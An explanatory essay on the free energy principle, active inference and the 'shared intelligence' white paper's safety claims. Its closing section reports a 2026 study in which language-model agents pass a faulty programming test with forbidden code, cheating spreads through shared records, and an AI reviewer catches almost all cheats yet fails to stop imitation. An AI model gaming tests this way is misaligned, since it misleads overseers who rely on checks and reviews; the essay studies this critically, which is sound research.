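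When the separation is imperfect, he measures the remaining dependence between inside and outside by conditional mutual information, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their true joint distribution, given the boundary, and the distribution they would have if they were independent. It is zero only for an exact boundary. In the coin example it is ln 2, or 0.693, at each instant and zero over histories. For two Gaussian variables with a remaining correlation r it is −½ ln(1 − r²), which gives 0.005 for a correlation of 0.1 and 0.144 for 0.5. The measure covers everything inside and outside at once, so the 10,000 faint correlations would give 0.35 instead of vanishing in an average.

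This makes "weak" a matter of degree that a modeller can check. By a standard inequality that the paper uses, if the leak is 0.005, treating the two sides as separate typically changes the probability of any event by at most about 0.05, which would be accurate enough for many purposes.

The paper also wrongly equates the leak with the extra free energy of the best description that treats inside and outside as separate. The two are equal for bell-curve distributions, but in general they differ because they measure divergence in opposite directions. For two evenly balanced binary variables that match 80 per cent of the time, the leak is 0.193 and the extra free energy is 0.223.

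Leaks are also hard to measure in practice. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) describes a test on a simulation of two reacting chemicals that form dividing spots. The test treats the flow of each chemical across a spot's edge as the blanket. Estimates of mutual information become unreliable with many variables, so the test summarizes the inside and outside with a few numbers. Because summaries can lose information but not create it, a positive result would reveal a real leak, but a result of zero would not prove that the blanket holds.

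Defining the boundary over histories also creates a problem for the theory of inference. A complete history includes what happens at the boundary after any given moment, which no organism can know at that moment. An observer with a full recording can use it to separate the system from its surroundings, but an organism acting in real time has only what its present state retains of the past.

### Least action and strange particles

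Friston, Da Costa and colleagues had already moved from states to paths in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022, published in a journal in 2023), on which Sakthivadivel is the third of seven authors. The paper requires the internal path to be independent of the external path given the boundary's path. It does not assume that a system ever reaches a steady state, which removes one of the main restrictions on Sakthivadivel's earlier work on maximum entropy.

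The method scores each path by its action, which is its surprisal. Suppose that a quantity tends to halve at every step, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Starting from 8, the path 8, 4, 2, 1 needs no noise, so it is the most probable path and has the least action. The path 8, 5, 2, 1 needs noise of +1 at the first step and −0.5 at the second. Its action is higher by half the sum of the squared noise terms, or 0.625, which makes it about 54 per cent as probable as the first path. In this formulation, the free energy principle is the claim that, given the boundary's path, the most probable internal path encodes a belief about the external path.

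Friston and colleagues use "particle" for anything with such a boundary, of any size, and sort particles by three distinctions:

- Dissipative particles are subject to random fluctuations, and conservative ones are not. Large objects are approximately conservative, because the fluctuations of their parts average out. Such a particle always follows the path of least action.
- Inert particles have no active states, while active particles do.
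- In an ordinary particle the active states influence the internal states directly. In a strange particle they do so only by way of the senses.

A heating system illustrates the last distinction. Its controller switches a heater on and off, and a thermometer measures the room's temperature. The system is ordinary if the controller receives a signal from the heater as well as the thermometer reading. It is strange (ignoring noise) if the controller receives only the reading, because the heater's state is then another hidden cause of that reading. An open window and a broken heater could produce the same reading. A description of the controller as inferring the causes of its readings must therefore include beliefs about its own actions.

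This is why a strange particle looks like an agent. If its internal states encode beliefs about what it is doing, an observer can describe its behaviour as planning. The most likely actions then appear to minimise expected free energy, which is the expected surprisal of the resulting sensations minus the information the action should bring. Sensations that are typical of the particle have low surprisal. Suppose that staying in bed has an expected surprisal of 1.0 and brings no information, while going to the window has an expected surprisal of 1.3 but settles a 50/50 question about rain. Settling the question brings ln 2, or 0.693, of information, so going to the window has an expected free energy of 0.607, lower than the 1.0 for staying in bed. The maximum entropy description had no such rule for choosing actions.

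According to the abstract, strange particles "(look as if they) infer their own actions" and "may be apt for describing sentient behaviour". The qualifier in parentheses is important because a particle without noise follows the path of least action without deliberating. Once its starting point and inputs are fixed, its equations allow no other path. The definition of a strange particle concerns which variables affect which and doesn't mention experience. The heating system meets this definition, though few people would call it sentient. Adding a single wire from the heater to the controller would make the system an ordinary particle. If strangeness made something sentient, a creature could therefore lose its sentience by gaining a more direct sense of its own movements.

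## The proposal for networks of shared intelligence and its case for safety

Markov blankets and strange particles describe one system and its surroundings, but a person's surroundings consist largely of other people, who model that person in turn. Friston, Ramstead and colleagues start from this observation in the white paper *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022; journal version 2024). They propose building advanced AI as a network of people and machines that exchange and align beliefs, instead of as one very large model, and they call the result shared intelligence.

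Sakthivadivel is the eleventh of the white paper's twenty authors. The paper has no statement of who wrote which part, though footnotes give his and Ramstead's email addresses. VERSES funded all the work. The text cites his paper on weak Markov blankets twice. The first citation appropriately supports the idea that a thing's missing connections define it. The second is used to support a much bolder claim, that any group of self-evidencing agents will come to share at least part of a generative model by interacting. His theorem is about how nearly separate two sets of variables are, and has no bearing on whether agents come to agree. The white paper also refers to simulations, which are more relevant to this claim.

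Sakthivadivel makes no statement about AI risk on his home page. He signed the white paper's arguments for safety jointly with others.

### From self-evidencing to shared intelligence

The white paper defines intelligence as an agent's capacity to gather evidence for a generative model of the world it senses. The agent updates its beliefs quickly (perception), adjusts the model's parameters more slowly (learning), and changes the model's structure more slowly still. Each process lowers free energy, which is complexity minus accuracy. Complexity is the divergence of the revised belief from the starting one. Accuracy is the average log-probability of the observation under the revised belief.

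In the rain example, raising the probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.659 improves accuracy by 0.540, from −1.158 to −0.618. Complexity rises from 0 to 0.273, so free energy falls by the difference, 0.267. The further an agent of this kind moves from its initial beliefs, the more complexity adds to its free energy. Friston and colleagues therefore expect it to prefer simple explanations and to need less data and energy than current systems.

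They set out five stages of development. The last two columns give their own rating of how far each stage had progressed and their timeframe for it.

| Stage | What the system does | Proof of principle | Timeframe |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0, systemic | Maps inputs to outputs to optimise a fixed objective, like today's deep learning | Already in use | None |
| S1, sentient | Plans by inference, seeking information and preferred outcomes | Established | 6 months |
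| S2, sophisticated | Plans by asking what it will believe after acting | Established | 1 year |
| S3, sympathetic | Takes the perspective of its users and of other AI | Provisional | 2 years |
| S4, shared | Forms a collective with people and other machines | Aspirational | 8 years |

"Sentient" here means only "responsive to sensory impressions". The other labels also need careful reading. Friston and colleagues equate S2 with what popular accounts call artificial general intelligence, yet they consider its proof of principle established, based on a 2017 paper about message passing in the brain. S2 evidently describes a style of planning, not a level of ability. Counting from the January 2024 revision, S3 was due in January 2026 and S4 is due in January 2032.

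### How agents pass beliefs

The white paper uses the example of six people feeling their way around a dark room to show that a group can gather evidence in parallel. One touches a tail, another a leg, another a trunk, and when they compare notes they conclude that there is an elephant in the room. One person could have learned the same thing by touching each part in turn. Gathering evidence as a group requires the members to share concepts such as "trunk" and a language for them.

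The formal version is a factor graph, a network whose nodes are the factors that multiply to give a generative model. One factor might cover what an object is and another where it is. Messages between nodes carry the numbers that summarise a belief. Each agent is a cluster of nodes, and agents can communicate when they hold copies of the same factor.

The rain example can include a second observer on another street, where the ground is also wet and there is a separate sprinkler. Each observer's evidence favours rain by 0.9 to 0.2. Multiplying both ratios into the starting odds of 0.3 to 0.7 gives 0.243 to 0.028, so the probability of rain rises to 0.897, compared with 0.659 for one observer.

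The same arithmetic gives the wrong answer if the second observer never looked outside and only repeated the first one's message. The result is still 0.897, and one more repetition raises it to 0.975, although only one person has seen wet ground. This can happen by accident in a network with loops, because a message can return to its sender through others. Each message therefore needs a label identifying its origin. Friston and colleagues require this too, along with a label for the factor that the message concerns. They expect agents to attend to the messages likely to provide the most information, and regard this as solved in principle for simple cases. They acknowledge in a footnote that agents who prefer certain partners can form echo chambers.

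### The protocol

The white paper proposes addressing these messages by location in space, and calls a shared modelling language and transaction protocol the first step towards the network. It cites P2874, a draft standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The Spatial Web Foundation developed the base specification, and IEEE ratified it on 28 May 2025, according to *IEEE Spatial Web Standard Approved*. The two main parts are the Hyperspace Modeling Language and the Hyperspace Transaction Protocol. VERSES's *Spatial Web Standards Approval* credits them with enabling "interoperability, explainability, and governance" of software agents.

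IEEE (2025) describes the standard as a way to connect drones, sensors, robots and software, including AI systems, and to request data about whatever lies within a given region of space. Machines of very different designs could use it, and an agent could follow it perfectly while sending another agent false beliefs. It can make agents explainable only if their messages reflect how they actually decide. The first step is complete on paper, but VERSES has since ended its AI research.

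### An agent built on active inference

VERSES did produce a working agent. *AXIOM* (2025) describes the agent, built by a team that included Conor Heins and Alexander Tschantz, who both signed the white paper. AXIOM divides a screen image into objects, learns simple patterns of motion such as falling and bouncing, and plans by minimising expected free energy. The team tested it on ten simple video games with single-coloured shapes. It played each for 10,000 steps, with ten random seeds. They compared it with BBF and DreamerV3, two deep-learning systems known for learning from little data.

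AXIOM's mean score beat those of BBF and DreamerV3 in six games, sometimes by a wide margin (206 against 4 and 6 in Hunt). It tied with the better of the two in two games and trailed both in another two. One of those was Cross, where it scored −68 against −48 and −27, so the team's summary that AXIOM did better or about as well in every game is too generous. AXIOM used at most 1.6 million parameters, while BBF used about 6.5 million and DreamerV3 420 million. This supports the hope for learning with fewer resources, although the team designed the games around objects that move smoothly and seldom interact, which matches the assumptions built into AXIOM.

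Another result fits less well with the white paper, in which Friston and colleagues call curiosity an "existential imperative" of intelligent systems. When the team removed the term that makes AXIOM seek information, its mean score rose in eight of the ten games, though often by less than the variation between runs. The team explains that curiosity can lead the agent into situations that are informative but lower its score.

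AXIOM plays alone, so it doesn't test any claims about networks, and it fits stage S1 better than S3. Ramstead, the white paper's second author, has since co-founded another company, Noumenal Labs. In his abstract for the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026) in September, he said he would cover both the uses of the free energy principle and the respects in which it "has yet to live up to the hype".

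### Readable beliefs

Friston and colleagues call current AI systems largely "black boxes". An agent with an explicit generative model would hold its beliefs as probabilities over distinct states of the world. An auditor could query those beliefs, and an investigator could retrace the agent's inferences after something went wrong.

AXIOM gives this argument some support. Its variables stand for the positions, colours and shapes of objects, and a plot of what it has learned shows where on the screen it predicts it will lose points. When the team changed the objects' colours halfway through a game, performance dipped because AXIOM classified them as new kinds of object. The team could see the cause, and restored performance by making AXIOM identify objects by shape alone.

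But the model had that readability because its designers decided in advance that the world consists of objects with positions and colours. The *AXIOM* team lists this as a limitation and leaves learning such assumptions from data to future work. A model that found its own categories in financial markets, for example, would still hold probabilities, but perhaps over thousands of unnamed states. The white paper argues that the pressure towards simplicity favours compact representations, which people find easier to interpret. That is plausible for a bouncing ball, but the simplest accurate model of a market may still be too large for anyone to read. Friston and colleagues also concede that biased data will produce biased systems whatever the technology, and that technical means alone cannot solve this.

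### Goals in the form of probabilities

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise a reward, and a common worry is that it will do so in ways nobody intended. The white paper proposes moving from a single reward to many preferences that the agent tries to satisfy together. Some are firm, such as not being eaten, and others are loose, such as wanting coffee in the morning but being happy with tea. The generative model encodes each preference as a prior probability, and the value of an outcome is the logarithm of its prior probability.

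This fixes the form of an agent's goals but not their content. Any reward r over a finite list of outcomes becomes a set of preferences through the rule

p ∝ exp(r)

Suppose a harmful outcome has a reward of 2 and a harmless one a reward of 0. The weights are 7.39 and 1, so the agent "expects" harm with probability 0.88. If one action is sure to cause harm and another is sure to avoid it, the agent chooses the harmful action, because its expected surprisal is 0.13, compared with 2.13 for the harmless one. Curiosity would change the choice only if the harmless action also provided more than 2 units of information, nearly three times as much as settling a 50/50 question.

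Friston and colleagues accept much of this, since they describe Bayesian reinforcement learning as the special case in which an agent has one very precise preference, for reward. AXIOM's preferences are for the points each game awards. If active inference includes reward maximisers, using it does not by itself make an agent safer than they are.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects to treating preferences as expectations at all. In *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), he points out that people can want something without expecting it, or the reverse. He also argues that predicting and acting require different learning methods, because a failed prediction reveals what the right prediction was, while a bad action doesn't reveal what would have been better.

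This objection also affects the case for readable beliefs. A fire forecaster and an arsonist could both assign a probability of 0.88 to a fire, and an auditor needs to know whether that number expresses a prediction or a preference. Active inference software can use separate distributions for what the agent predicts and what it prefers. The "as if" descriptions of physical systems are less helpful, because they derive a system's preferences from the states it tends to occupy.

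*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) finds none of his arguments both valid and strong, although its author expects active inference to fail as a general theory of agency for other reasons. A defender in the comments under *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* suggests that designers could observe how people make decisions in some field, record the distribution of actions and outcomes, and train an agent to reproduce it. They could then train a second agent to achieve somewhat better outcomes while keeping the distribution of actions the same, which should rule out drastic measures.

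Byrnes replies that most human actions, such as deciding what to think about, are invisible, and that the outcomes that matter most for advanced AI, such as new inventions, have no precedent in the data. Keeping the distribution of actions the same is also weak protection, because a pharmacist could dispense the usual drugs in the usual quantities to the wrong patients without changing it. Safety would then depend on whether the designers had measured the right outcomes.

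### Agents that model other minds

The white paper treats alignment, the problem of giving AI values compatible with ours, as part of a broader capacity for sympathy. Agents that share parts of their generative models and can take another's perspective should understand the world similarly enough to coordinate. VERSES went further on its website, describing this stage as the ability to understand "the thoughts and feelings of both humans and other AIs".

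But understanding someone is as useful for exploiting them as for helping them. A fraudster has to know what the victim believes. Friston and colleagues mention predator-prey relationships among the outcomes to avoid, but do not explain how to avoid them. The closest they come is to claim that shared models give rise to shared goals. Yet agents can share most of a model without sharing the part that contains their preferences. Two chess players agree about the rules and the position, and may each understand the other's plans well, but they want opposite results.

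### Many intelligences instead of one

Friston and colleagues expect superintelligence to emerge from a network in which people are "integral participants". They argue that the network must protect individuality to work, because each person knows things that nobody else does. They write that radical beliefs may emerge but "cannot by definition be the norm", and that some nodes could monitor the rest.

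The definition offers little protection, because a harmful belief that most agents adopt is no longer unusual. The white paper acknowledges that a network might lose its diversity or that powerful people might abuse it, and calls for regulation and social policy as well as technology. The strongest objection is that errors and bad habits can spread through the same links that agents use to pool their knowledge.

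In *Topological constraints on self-organisation in locally interacting systems*, Sacco, Sakthivadivel and Levin (2025) study when parts that interact only locally can maintain a shared pattern. They start with a pattern that fills the whole network and work out whether a break in it would lower the free energy. Free energy here is the thermodynamic kind, energy minus temperature times entropy. A break raises the energy because the parts on either side of it disagree, but it also adds entropy because it could occur in many places. At equilibrium, breaks appear when the entropy term outweighs the added energy.

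A break in a chain takes at most a fixed amount of energy, however long the chain is. With two possible patterns, a temperature of 1 and a break energy of 5, breaks become favourable once there are 149 places for them. Raising the break energy to 10 increases this number to about 22,000, but breaks still become favourable in a long enough chain. In a two-dimensional grid, the energy needed grows with the length of the boundary between patterns, so a common pattern can survive at low temperatures.

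A simple language model that picks each word based on a fixed window of earlier words behaves like a chain. Sacco and colleagues prove that such a model cannot hold one pattern indefinitely, and conclude that this explains why language models fail to produce long, coherent texts. The proof does not fully support this conclusion, because it gives no length at which coherence fails, and for a given model that length could exceed any text people need.

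Their result on hierarchies is closer to the white paper's plan. If every member of a group interacts with every other, each group can be uniform while groups differ from one another, which would allow both coordination and diversity. But the proof guarantees this only if there are more than nⁿ/e groups of size n for each one that differs. That is about 10 groups for groups of three, and 3.7 billion for groups of ten. Larger groups might also achieve this under other conditions. The model also assumes fixed links and equilibrium, and it gives all stored patterns the same energy, so it does not favour a true or harmless pattern over any other.

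Sacco and colleagues suggest that a system can stay coherent longer by interacting with its environment, as animals do when they leave marks for one another. Teams of AI agents can do something similar with shared records. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating spreads when agents can see each other's work. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that only forbidden code could pass.

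In twelve networks of 256 agents, each agent saw what six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents never did. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. That comparison alone could mislead, because only exposure to the planted cheater was random. But Vaid also varied the shared record directly, and for one model, gpt-4.1, adding a single accepted cheat raised cheating from 9 to 86 per cent.

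Monitoring was less effective than the white paper's plan would need. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labelled as rejected by the reviewer. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In the networks, they held cheating to 12 per cent instead of 30, and in a test on teams, two warnings cut cheats from 61 in 80 to 2. Communication therefore spread warnings as well as cheating. When the networks moved on to a second problem, no agents cheated.

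Evidence from outside such experiments is harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which bad behaviour seems to have spread through a message board, but adds that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

Vaid's agents were language models, which belong to stage S0, so the percentages do not apply to active inference agents, though the mechanism could. A neighbour's work can show an agent both how to do something and that others accept it, and agents that share beliefs about what is normal would be open to the same influence. The response also depends on the agent. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, which Vaid thinks may partly reflect its alignment training.
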